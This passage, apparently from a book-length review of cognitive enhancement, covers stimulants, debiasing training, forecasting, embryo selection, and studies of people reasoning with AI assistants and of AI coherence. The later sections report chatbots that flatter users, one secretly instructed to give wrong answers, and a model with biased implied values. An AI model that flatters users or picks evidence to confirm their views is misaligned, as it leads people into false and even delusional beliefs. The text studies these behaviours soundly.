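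Participants found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs made no clear difference. Their final bags were worth slightly less on the drugs than on placebo, although they put in more effort. The table shows how much more time they took and how many more times they added or removed an item. The last column shows the correlation across participants between gain in value per move on the drug and on placebo.

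| Drug | Extra time per problem | Extra moves | Correlation with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 29 seconds | 6.1 | −0.43 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 19 seconds | 7.2 | −0.21 |
| Modafinil | 9 seconds (could be chance) | 1.9 (could be chance) | −0.55 |

On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones on placebo. The value they gained per move fell on all three drugs. Part of that fall is arithmetic, since making more moves to reach the same bag lowers the gain per move. But Bowman and colleagues also looked at the first full bag each person put together, and on the drugs it shared fewer items with the best solution. People seemed to be persisting longer with a search that was less systematic from the start.

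The negative correlations mean that people who scored above average on placebo tended to score below average on the drugs, and vice versa. The reversal was small: someone 10 points above the average on placebo tended to score about 1.3 points below the average on methylphenidate. Measurement noise alone would not explain this, because it pulls a correlation towards zero, not past it. But 40 people is a small group for comparing individuals, and it is odd that people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, since the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways.

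Other research also suggests that stimulants do least for able people. Mihailov and Savulescu (2018), in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, cite studies in which methylphenidate improved working memory in people whose working memory was poor to begin with, but impaired it in people whose working memory was good. Colzato, Hommel and Beste (2020), in *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement*, explain that people tend to perform best with a medium level of brain signalling chemicals such as dopamine, so a drug that raises the level helps someone who has too little and harms someone who already has enough. If that is right, stimulants may bring weak or tired reasoners up towards the ordinary level, but they are a poor way to bring strong ones closer to the ideal.

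### Slower chess

Stimulants slow chess players down too. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017), Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues gave 39 men modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo on different days, and had them play 15-minute games against a program set to each player's strength. All three substances made the players think for longer, and they lost more games by running out of time. Across all 3,059 games, none of the substances improved their results. Players did better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on placebo only when the researchers left out games lost on time or adjusted for game length.

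ECNP's press release *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017) compares the adjusted gain to rising from number 5,000 in the world to 3,500. But leaving out games lost on time can make a drug appear to help when it doesn't. Suppose a man wins 50 games out of 100 on placebo and never runs out of time. On a drug he wins the same 50, but runs out of time in ten difficult games he would have lost anyway. Leaving out those ten raises his win rate from 50 percent to 56 percent (50 out of 90).

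The extra thought may still have been useful. Mihailov and Savulescu suggest that the drugs made players less likely to answer a move immediately, giving them time to notice better replies. Chess teachers also tell beginners to pause before replying. Such a pause might help someone solve the bat-and-ball problem, but it would not teach them to use base rates.

### Confidence on modafinil

A drug can also affect how well people judge their own performance. Baranski and Pigeau (1997) kept people awake for 64 hours and tested them on mental addition and a visual task. People on placebo got worse as the hours passed but could still tell how well they were doing, as could people on dextroamphetamine. People on modafinil overestimated their performance, especially two to four hours after taking the drug. Another trial, *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving*,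 found that modafinil helped sleepy drivers somewhat but might make them overconfident.

Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025), in *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, tested 11 student pilots through a night without sleep. The pilots' ratings of their own performance matched their reaction times moderately well on placebo, but had no clear relation to them on modafinil. However, the pilots had less decline to notice on modafinil, because their average reaction time slowed only from 322 milliseconds in the morning to 333 at 4 a.m., compared with 326 to 383 on placebo. All 11 also correctly guessed when they had taken modafinil, so their expectations may have influenced their ratings.

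Most of the evidence that modafinil causes overconfidence comes from sleep-deprived people, although Colzato and colleagues treat it as an established side effect. In rested people, according to Van Cutsem and colleagues, earlier research found only a trend towards mild overconfidence, and another study found no effect on confidence. Overconfidence may therefore be a problem mainly for pilots, doctors and soldiers on night duty, who also have the most reason to take the drug. If it makes a tired pilot overconfident, she may not recognise that she is slow and should hand over the controls.

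### Gains and losses from electrical stimulation

Some researchers try to improve learning by passing a weak current through electrodes on the scalp. In 2013 Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh reported that this could help one ability and harm another. Over six days, volunteers learned by trial and error which numbers unfamiliar symbols stood for, such as a cylinder for five. One group received current over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, which helps people process quantities. A second received it over the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, and a third received fake stimulation.

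The parietal group learned the values best but recalled them least automatically. Psychologists can test automatic recall by asking which of two symbols is printed larger. Someone who recalls the values automatically will hesitate when the symbol with the higher value is printed smaller, much as people hesitate to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. The prefrontal group learned more slowly but recalled the values more automatically.

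According to Gizmodo, there were 19 volunteers, which leaves six or seven in each group, so the result needs repeating on a much larger scale. Colzato and colleagues nevertheless cite it to argue that brain networks compete for limited capacity, so a gain in one function should generally mean a loss in another. That seems too strong, because Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a child can learn to read without getting worse at arithmetic. The principle is more plausible for abilities that conflict, such as concentrating on one task and noticing when something else matters more.

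Other stimulation studies have had more encouraging results. In *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition*, Lazzaro, Fucà and colleagues (2022) found improvements in handling numbers or doing arithmetic in 20 of the 26 reports they reviewed. Good judgement sometimes needs these skills, but a person can calculate faster without weighing evidence any better, as the research on politics and numeracy showed.

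### Training people to avoid biases

Training can target reasoning itself. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had people either watch a 30-minute video about three biases or play a detective game for about an hour. In the first experiment's game, players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions on limited evidence. After each level, the game explains the biases, shows players how biased their decisions were, and gives them practice problems with feedback.

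The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (looking for evidence that fits a hypothesis instead of evidence that could refute it), and the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character when circumstances explain it better. The second covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that other people think as we do. The table shows how far average bias scores fell from their level before training.

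| Training | Immediately | Two or three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46 percent | 35 percent |
| Video, first experiment | 19 percent | 20 percent |
| Game, second experiment | 32 percent | 24 percent |
| Video, second experiment | 26 percent | 19 percent |

Intelligence does little to prevent anchoring or the bias blind spot. Yet three months after people played a training game for an hour, their anchoring scores were 0.63 standard deviations lower than before, and in the first experiment the blind spot was 0.89 standard deviations smaller after two months. This supports the view that much bias comes from gaps in what people have learned, and a more powerful mind could have such gaps too.

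The training also carried over to problems it had not covered. The first game taught players about three forms of confirmation bias, but the tests measured six. Two months later, players had improved by 0.65 standard deviations on the three untaught forms and did about as well on those as on the taught forms. However, everyone in these experiments received some training, so part of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests again. About a fifth of the participants skipped the later test.

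Players who know they are being tested for bias will be on their guard, so Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, checked whether the training would help people who had no reminder of it. They gave the game to 290 graduate business students, some before and some after an ordinary course assignment about whether a racing team with a history of engine failures should enter a race. The case is based on the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Before that launch, engineers compared only the flights with damaged seals. Including the flights with undamaged seals would have shown them that cold weather was dangerous.

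Students who had already played the game were 29 percent less likely to choose to race, which was the worse decision. If 70 of 100 untrained students chose to race, for instance, about 50 of 100 trained students would. Trained students also wrote fewer arguments in favour of racing. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* adds that they were less confident in their choices, and that the effect was as strong after six weeks or more as after 11 days. This is good evidence that the lesson lasted and people used it unprompted. However, the timetable decided who trained first, rather than random assignment. The result held when the researchers compared only students who had trained the day before or the day after the assignment, and when they accounted for grades and test scores. This is a single experiment, and Morewedge helped to create the game.

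### Does better numeracy make people more coherent?

*The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments* (Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters, 2021) tested whether practice with numbers would also make people's beliefs more consistent. Some participants spent six sessions of 20 to 30 minutes estimating sums or differences, using either numerals or clouds of dots. Others practised remembering sequences of squares. Everyone then estimated risks such as the chance that someone would steal something from them in the next year, and the chance that someone would break into their home and steal something. As in the Linda problem, the second risk can't be higher than the first.

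People who had practised with numbers gave inconsistent answers 33 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A second measure, which counted inconsistencies differently, gave a statistically clearer result, but the averages printed for it contradict the written conclusion. More than half of those who began had dropped out by the last session, and the rest took the test straight after it. Practice with numbers may make people's answers more consistent, but this experiment is weak evidence for that.

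### Forecasting tournaments

The best evidence that training improves judgement comes from forecasting tournaments that the United States intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the probability of events such as elections, wars and treaties, and randomly assigned some of them to training that took less than an hour. The training taught people, among other things, to start with how often similar events had happened, to average different estimates, and to review their mistakes.

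In 2016 Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported that this training had improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent in each of the four years, measured by the squared-error score described earlier, in which zero is perfect. A forecaster who gives a probability of 70 percent to an event that then happens scores 0.18. A score 10 percent better is 0.162, which she would have got by saying 71.5 percent. The gain on any one question is small, but it is worth an hour's work, and it lasted through a tournament season of many months.

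The tournaments have an advantage over the tests of bias because nobody knew the answers during the training, so the trainers could not have taught people to give the answers the researchers wanted. Mellers and her colleagues also found in 2014 that training and teamwork each improved calibration, so that events people called 70 percent likely came closer to happening 70 percent of the time. Chang and his colleagues found that training, practice and cognitive ability each made a largely separate contribution to accuracy, so even clever forecasters could benefit from training.

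These trials don't show whether training helps when people want a particular answer. The forecasters knew their predictions would be checked against events and scored. The mechanic who risks losing customers over gun control has no such reason to be accurate. A course might teach him how to consider the evidence against his side, but he would also need to be willing to do it.

### Choosing embryos

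Bostrom and Sandberg wrote in 2009 about the tiny effects of single genetic variants. Geneticists have since learned to add up the effects of many thousands of variants into one number, called a polygenic score. Couples having fertility treatment can pay a company to calculate scores for their embryos, then choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence or schooling.

The expected gain depends on how well the score predicts IQ and on how many embryos there are to choose from. Roughly, it is

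15 × r × 0.71 × k

The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score is 15 × r × 0.71 × k IQ points. Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ in the population. The factor of 0.71 accounts for siblings differing less in their genes than strangers do. The last term, k, is how far the highest-scoring embryo should be above the group's average, which is 1.16 standard deviations for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

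If the score accounts for 5 percent of the differences in IQ, its correlation with IQ is 0.22, and choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos gains about 2.8 points. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selection using the scores then available would gain about 2.5 points, though results for any one child could vary widely. With a correlation of 0.4 and ten embryos, the gain would be 6.5 points. *The Guardian* reported in October 2024 that an American start-up, Heliospect Genomics, was telling prospective customers to expect more than six.

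Such figures may be too high for real families. A genetic score can predict schooling partly because parents with high-scoring genes tend to provide more books and help with homework. Choosing among one couple's embryos does not capture that part, because they would all grow up in the same home. Aysu Okbay and colleagues found in a 2022 study of about three million people that the link between a score for schooling and actual schooling fell by roughly half once they took the parents' scores into account. Many couples also have fewer than ten usable embryos, and some embryos never lead to a birth.

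These gains imply little change in rationality. Even if the 0.54 correlation between intelligence and rationality arose entirely because intelligence improves rationality, 2.8 extra IQ points would move an average child to about the 54th percentile for rationality, and 6.5 points to the 59th.

Embryo selection could in principle target good judgement directly, but the data needed to do so doesn't exist yet. Geneticists build the scores used to rank embryos from studies of hundreds of thousands of people or more. These studies usually record years of schooling, and some include a short reasoning test, because both are cheap to collect. No study of that size has measured how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, or how readily they change their minds. Parents who choose the embryo with the highest score are therefore selecting for success in school and on tests. This selection improves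 calibration or open-mindedness only to the extent that those traits go with that success. The first known birth after this kind of screening, in that case for disease risks, was in 2020, so it will be many years before anyone can test how such children reason as adults.

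## Does reasoning with an AI assistant improve judgement?

AI assistants usually improve people's answers, but they do less to help people tell good answers from bad ones. An assistant can change a person's answer, her knowledge of how good it is, and what she can do later without help. Someone who asks a chatbot about the rare-disease problem and copies down "2 percent" has given the right answer, but she may not know whether to trust it, and she may say 95 percent again when she works alone next week.

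### Following right and wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do when an assistant is sometimes wrong. Across three experiments, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at puzzles like the bat and ball, in which the tempting answer is wrong. On most puzzles they could consult ChatGPT, using the 2024 model GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation.

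The table shows the percentage of puzzles people got right in two of the experiments. It includes puzzles on which they could have consulted the assistant but didn't.

| | First experiment | Third experiment, no incentives | Third experiment, incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8 | 42.4 | 64.2 |
| Assistant right | 71.0 | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Assistant wrong | 31.5 | 30.7 | 45.5 |

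In the first experiment, people consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The assistant misled people less often than the 80 percent suggests, because many of them would have given the tempting answer anyway. But in the second experiment, people who consulted it at least twice, with no time limit, got 80 percent of puzzles right when it was right and only 20 percent when it was wrong. Without it, people got 47 percent right.

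People still did slightly better on average with an assistant that was wrong half of the time, getting about 51 percent right in the first experiment instead of 46 percent. Bad advice doesn't lower the score of someone who would have been wrong without it.

In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20 percent for people without incentives or feedback. Yet the assistant's mistakes still lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points among people with incentives and feedback, and by 12 points among the others. Incentives and feedback seem to have made people more accurate overall without specifically protecting them from bad advice. This comparison is rough, because each person attempted only one puzzle without the assistant.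 The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

People resisted wrong answers better if they trusted AI less, enjoyed effortful thinking more, or scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test. This supports the convergence view, although in the second experiment intelligence didn't clearly affect whether people followed the assistant. These puzzles also have answers that people can check. Anyone who can solve the bat-and-ball problem can see that 10 pence is wrong, but someone who asks an assistant whether to change careers can't check the advice in the same way.

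Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a more reliable system can be the best policy, and their participants had no warning that someone had told ChatGPT to give wrong answers. As assistants improve, checking their answers will reveal mistakes less often. People who stop checking will then make fewer mistakes, but they will make the same ones as their assistant.

### Knowing how good an answer is

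Deferring to an AI assistant is riskier when people can't tell which of its answers are right. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the assistant raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, while accuracy rose by only about five points. In the third experiment, people were about as confident in their answers when the assistant was wrong as when it was right.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, studied how well people judge their own scores. They gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. Participants averaged 13.0 right answers, about 3.5 more than people had managed without help in an earlier study, but on average they thought they had got 16.5 right. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so they would have scored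 slightly higher by copying its answers. Fifty-nine percent described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer.

The second study by Fernandes and colleagues suggests that ChatGPT did not cause people's overconfidence. The researchers compared people who used ChatGPT with people who worked alone, 452 in all, and promised everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately. People with ChatGPT scored 13.3 and guessed 17.1, while people without it scored 9.7 and guessed 13.6. ChatGPT raised scores and guesses by about the same amount, so both groups overestimated themselves by nearly four points.

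The same was true of single answers. If we took one right and one wrong answer from the same person and chose the one she was more confident about, we would choose the right answer about 62 percent of the time for people with ChatGPT and 61 percent for people without it. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

Knowing about AI did not help people judge their scores. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was only about 0.2 in both studies, so it accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in overestimation. Self-rated skill at using AI or evaluating it critically was even more weakly related to overestimation. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, overstates these results in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* by saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". All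 of the measures of AI literacy were also self-reported, and people who overrate their test scores may overrate their technical knowledge too.

### What people can do without the assistant

Practising with an AI assistant can improve people's performance while they use it but leave them worse at the task without it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which 994 students practised with AI tutors. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better during practice than students without one, but 17 percent worse on a later test without AI. A tutor designed to protect learning raised practice scores by 127 percent and avoided most of the later loss.

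That tutor restricted the help students could get, whereas Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried to change how people used an assistant without restricting it. In their trial, 704 people practised fractions and then took a test alone. The assistant offered guidance by default but gave complete solutions on request. Between exercises, some people saw a message that described how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skills, and asked them to reflect on how well they understood the material.

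This feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete solution, and raised their odds of success on the later test by half. For example, someone who would otherwise get 50 percent of the test right would get about 60 percent with the feedback. Maier and colleagues also tried rewarding effort, giving 10 points for a correct answer reached with little or no help, but only one if the person had requested the full solution. They found no evidence that the points changed either outcome. Perhaps feedback also did more than money in Shaw and Nave's experiment, although the two tasks were very different.

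Adding fractions is a narrow skill, but applying the rules of good judgement also takes practice. Someone whose assistant always supplies the base rate may never learn to look for it herself. That matters little as long as she has the assistant and thinks to ask it, but she may not ask when the answer already seems obvious.

### Conspiracy theories and forecasts

Evidence from an AI assistant sometimes changes minds about charged subjects, though the research on politics and numeracy gave little reason to hope that skill alone would. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular arguments, while others discussed something unrelated with it. The debunking conversations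 reduced belief by about 20 percent on average, so someone who began at 80 on a 100-point scale would typically end at about 64. The reduction was still present two months later, occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and extended to conspiracy theories they had not discussed.

*Science* later published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the researchers had reported inconsistencies in how they applied the paper's screening criteria. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the reduction was again about 20 percent.

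Follow-up experiments support the finding. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people and found that most changes made little difference. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the conversations worked whether or not participants knew they were talking to a machine. Similar conversations with another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories among Americans who held them.

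These results count against a strong version of the persistence view, because many people partly gave up a cherished belief when they met good evidence against it. But the researchers chose the target and told the assistant which side to argue. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the assistant's claims in the original study as true and none as false. People in Shaw and Nave's experiments were also willing to believe a fluent assistant, which led them to wrong answers about as readily as to right ones. Better beliefs after a conversation are therefore weak evidence that someone has become better at judging evidence.

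Forecasting is a harder test because nobody yet knows the answers. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked 991 people to make six forecasts each. Some could consult an assistant instructed to reason like an expert forecaster, others had one instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and a control group had a weaker model that gave no predictions. Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group.

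Surprisingly, the assistant with bad instructions helped nearly as much. Perhaps even a careless estimate from a well-informed model was better than most people's first guess. When the researchers excluded one unusual question, the good forecaster had a clearer advantage, with an improvement of 41 percent compared with 29 percent for the badly instructed assistant. But because one question out of six changed the result that much, the experiment gives little evidence of how large the benefit would be on other questions.

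### How flattery can mislead a careful user

The assistants that debunked conspiracy theories had instructions to disagree. Without such instructions, chatbots tend to agree with their users, partly because users give agreeable answers higher ratings during training. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. He eventually suspected the chatbot of flattering him, but his delusion continued to grow.

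Chandra and colleagues built a model to see whether flattery could mislead even someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. Suppose vaccines are safe, but a woman starts out undecided. Each relevant fact has a 60 percent chance of pointing towards safety and a 40 percent chance of pointing towards danger, as a report of a severe allergic reaction would. The conversation then repeats four steps:

1. She states a view. If she is 70 percent confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 percent of the time.
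2. The assistant looks up two facts.
3. It mentions one of them.
4. She updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, assuming that it picked the fact at random.

An impartial assistant does pick at random, so 40 percent of the facts she hears point towards danger. A truthful flatterer picks a fact that agrees with her whenever it has one. If she says vaccines are dangerous, it can support her unless both facts point towards safety. That happens 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so she hears a fact on her side 64 percent of the time. If she says vaccines are safe, she hears a fact pointing towards danger only when both facts do, which is 16 percent of the time. Combining the two cases gives these figures:

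| Her confidence that vaccines are dangerous | Next fact points towards danger, impartial assistant | Next fact points towards danger, truthful flatterer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| 60 percent | 40 percent | 45 percent |
| 71 percent | 40 percent | 50 percent |
| 90 percent | 40 percent | 59 percent |
| 99 percent | 40 percent | 64 percent |

Each fact multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so three misleading facts in a row raise her confidence in the falsehood from 50 to 77 percent. By then, most of what she hears supports the falsehood, and her confidence tends to keep rising. With these numbers, about 15 percent of users would eventually become 99 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, compared with less than 1 percent of those with an impartial assistant. If the flattering assistant invents facts every time, half of the users end up that sure.

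This simulated user calculates ideally but wrongly assumes that the assistant chooses facts at random, and thinking faster would not correct that mistake. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated a user who knows that assistants may flatter and who estimates from the conversation how often hers does. She went wrong much less often than the first user, but still more often than with an impartial assistant. She had more trouble detecting a flattering assistant that told the truth than one that invented facts.

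If a user's expectations about an assistant's flattery are right on average, then for every time she becomes 99 percent sure of something false, she must become that sure of something true at least 99 times. Starting from even odds, no more than about 1 percent of such users could become 99 percent sure of the falsehood, averaged over assistants that flatter more and less. In the model, understanding the source of one's evidence therefore removes most of the danger. The remaining risk could still matter, since 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people.

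Real users may not know that an assistant is selecting evidence to suit them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone saw 2, 4, 6, guessed a rule, saw another set from a chatbot, and guessed again. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but someone might guess that they go up by two. If the chatbot then shows her 8, 10, 12, she will become more confident without learning that her rule is too narrow, which she could have learned from a set such as 14, 2, 36.

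When the chatbot used sets from a random list, regardless of what people thought the rule was, 29.5 percent of them found it. With an ordinary chatbot that had no instructions about which sets to choose, only 5.9 percent did. That was no better than the 8.4 percent who succeeded with a chatbot told to confirm their guesses, and both chatbots raised people's confidence by a similar amount. More people dropped out before the final questions when the sets were random, which may have affected the comparison, but a fivefold difference is hard to explain that way.

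## Do AI systems become more coherent and impartial as they become more capable?

More capable AI systems make fewer mistakes, but they don't reliably become more coherent or impartial. Larger language models contradict themselves less on some tests but not on others. In a 2026 experiment, several leading systems drew different conclusions from the same data depending on whether it was labeled "alcohol" or "vaccine".

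Researchers can ask an AI model the same question thirty times, with the model having no memory of earlier attempts. Psychologists can't do this with people, because someone who has seen the bat-and-ball problem remembers it. Researchers can also compare small and large models from the same family, which is a little like comparing a mind before and after enhancement.

### Random and systematic errors

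Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by making the same mistake every time or by making different ones. They used a standard rule from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a system's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a system that makes the same mistake every time and 1 for one whose mistakes cancel out on average.

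Suppose someone repeatedly asks an older and a newer AI system to estimate the weight of a ship's cargo from the same photograph. The older system's estimates average 6 tonnes too high, with a standard deviation of 8 tonnes. The newer system's estimates average 2 tonnes too high, with a standard deviation of 4 tonnes. The table shows the squared errors for both systems, and how averaging several of the newer system's answers affects its squared error.

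| | Systematic error | Random error | Total | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 36 | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |
| Newer system | 4 | 16 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Newer system, average of 4 answers | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Newer system, average of 16 answers | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |

The newer system has less systematic error and less random error than the older one, and its total error is 80 percent lower. Its error-incoherence, the share of its error that is random, is still higher because systematic error fell by a larger proportion than random error.

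Averaging E answers divides the random error by E but doesn't change the systematic error, so the newer system's total error can't fall below 4 however many answers are averaged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with OpenAI's o4-mini, using 320 answers to each question in a set of science questions. They also point out that averaging is often impossible for a system that acts in the world. Sixteen attempts to delete the right file, for example, can't be averaged the way sixteen estimates of a cargo's weight can.

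The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which date from 2025 and are now old. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI system should behave. Across all these tasks, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, for example, Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time.

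Model size had no such consistent effect. Hägele and colleagues sorted general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, treating longer reasoning as a sign of difficulty. Larger models were more accurate on both easy and hard questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions, but it stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

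On the hardest questions, the larger models reduced their systematic error at least as fast as their random error. This fits poorly with the idea that greater cognitive power removes random slips and leaves systematic errors in place. The pattern was clearer when Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their systematic error fell faster than their random error.

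However, these tasks all had a right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training had aimed at it. They expect systematic error to dominate in very capable systems trained to aim at the wrong thing. A model that learns a bad target perfectly will consistently miss the right one, just as a poorly informed person who thought longer about the United Nations would only get closer to the wrong answer of 46 members.

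### What critics said about "incoherence"

Critics objected to the measure's name because it describes only how much of a system's error is random, not how many mistakes the system makes or how consistently it behaves when it succeeds. A program that answers "C" to every question has an error-incoherence of zero, because its mistakes never vary. An almost perfect system whose rare mistakes are random has an error-incoherence close to 1. Yet most people would call the second system more coherent, and it could be much better at pursuing a goal over a long time.

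Part of the paper's evidence concerns coherence in a looser sense. In a survey, one group of people ranked animals, famous humans, organisations and AI systems by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But a large company may look less coherent than a thermostat simply because it pursues more aims, so these impressions are weak evidence about errors. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

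Critics also questioned whether long reasoning causes scattered errors, since models reason for longer about harder questions. Hägele and colleagues had tried to rule out difficulty as the explanation by dividing the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual for that question and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the group with more reasoning.

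That comparison controls for the difficulty of the questions, but other explanations remain. A short argument may lead to only one or two of the available answers, while a long one could lead to any of them, in which case long arguments would produce more varied answers whichever model wrote them. A model might also write more because it has already switched between answers several times. When the researchers gave models a larger allowance for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more a result of a model's difficulty with a question than a cause of it.

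### Do AI preferences fit together?

Decision theorists use "coherence" differently, to mean that an agent's preferences don't conflict. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models for this kind of coherence, using 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

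They then looked for circular preferences, like those of Thorstad's car buyer. Choosing by coin toss would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced one in less than 1 percent.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether a single set of scores could explain each model's choices. They gave every outcome x an average score μ(x) and a spread σ(x), to allow for choices that vary from one attempt to the next. The probability of preferring x to y is then

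P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If two outcomes have average scores of 2 and 1, and each has a spread of 1, the model should choose the first 76 percent of the time. These scores predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

Larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. Their score for an even chance of $100 or nothing was closer to the average of their scores for the two outcomes. The same was true when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, a large model's score for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the average of its scores for individual Democratic candidates, weighted by the probabilities it gave them. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring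 option a little over 60 percent of the time.

Most of this supports the convergence view, but the models' attitude to time does not fit it so well. Larger models' choices between money now and money later more closely followed a curve called hyperbolic discounting, on which a sum of money A that arrives after t months is worth

A ÷ (1 + k × t)

Suppose k is 0.2. Then $110 next month is worth about $92 today, so the agent will take $100 now. But $110 in 31 months is worth $15.28 today and $100 in 30 months is worth $14.29, so the agent will plan to wait for the larger sum. Thirty months later, it will take the $100 instead. Many humans make choices like this, which economists usually regard as inconsistent. Mazeika and colleagues instead emphasise that the curve gives considerable weight to the distant future.

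Coherent preferences can also be unfair. Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, implied it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. They note that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. They tested only models from early 2025 or before.

### A harder test of coherence

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that one can always find scores to fit a fixed list of choices, and that a better test is whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a good car to a holiday should also prefer a better car to the same holiday.

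Ajayi and colleagues took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had an AI model write three worse and three better versions of each. Each model they tested then chose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 series of seven percentages per model, each showing how often the model chose the different versions over one alternative. A series passed if the percentage never fell as the versions improved. The table shows how many series passed for the six models tested both with and without written reasoning before each answer.

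| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (small) | 25.3 percent | 58.2 percent |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (medium) | 54.1 percent | 74.3 percent |
| GPT-5.4 (large) | 41.3 percent | 58.6 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 percent | 80.1 percent |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 percent | 74.0 percent |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 percent | 70.7 percent |

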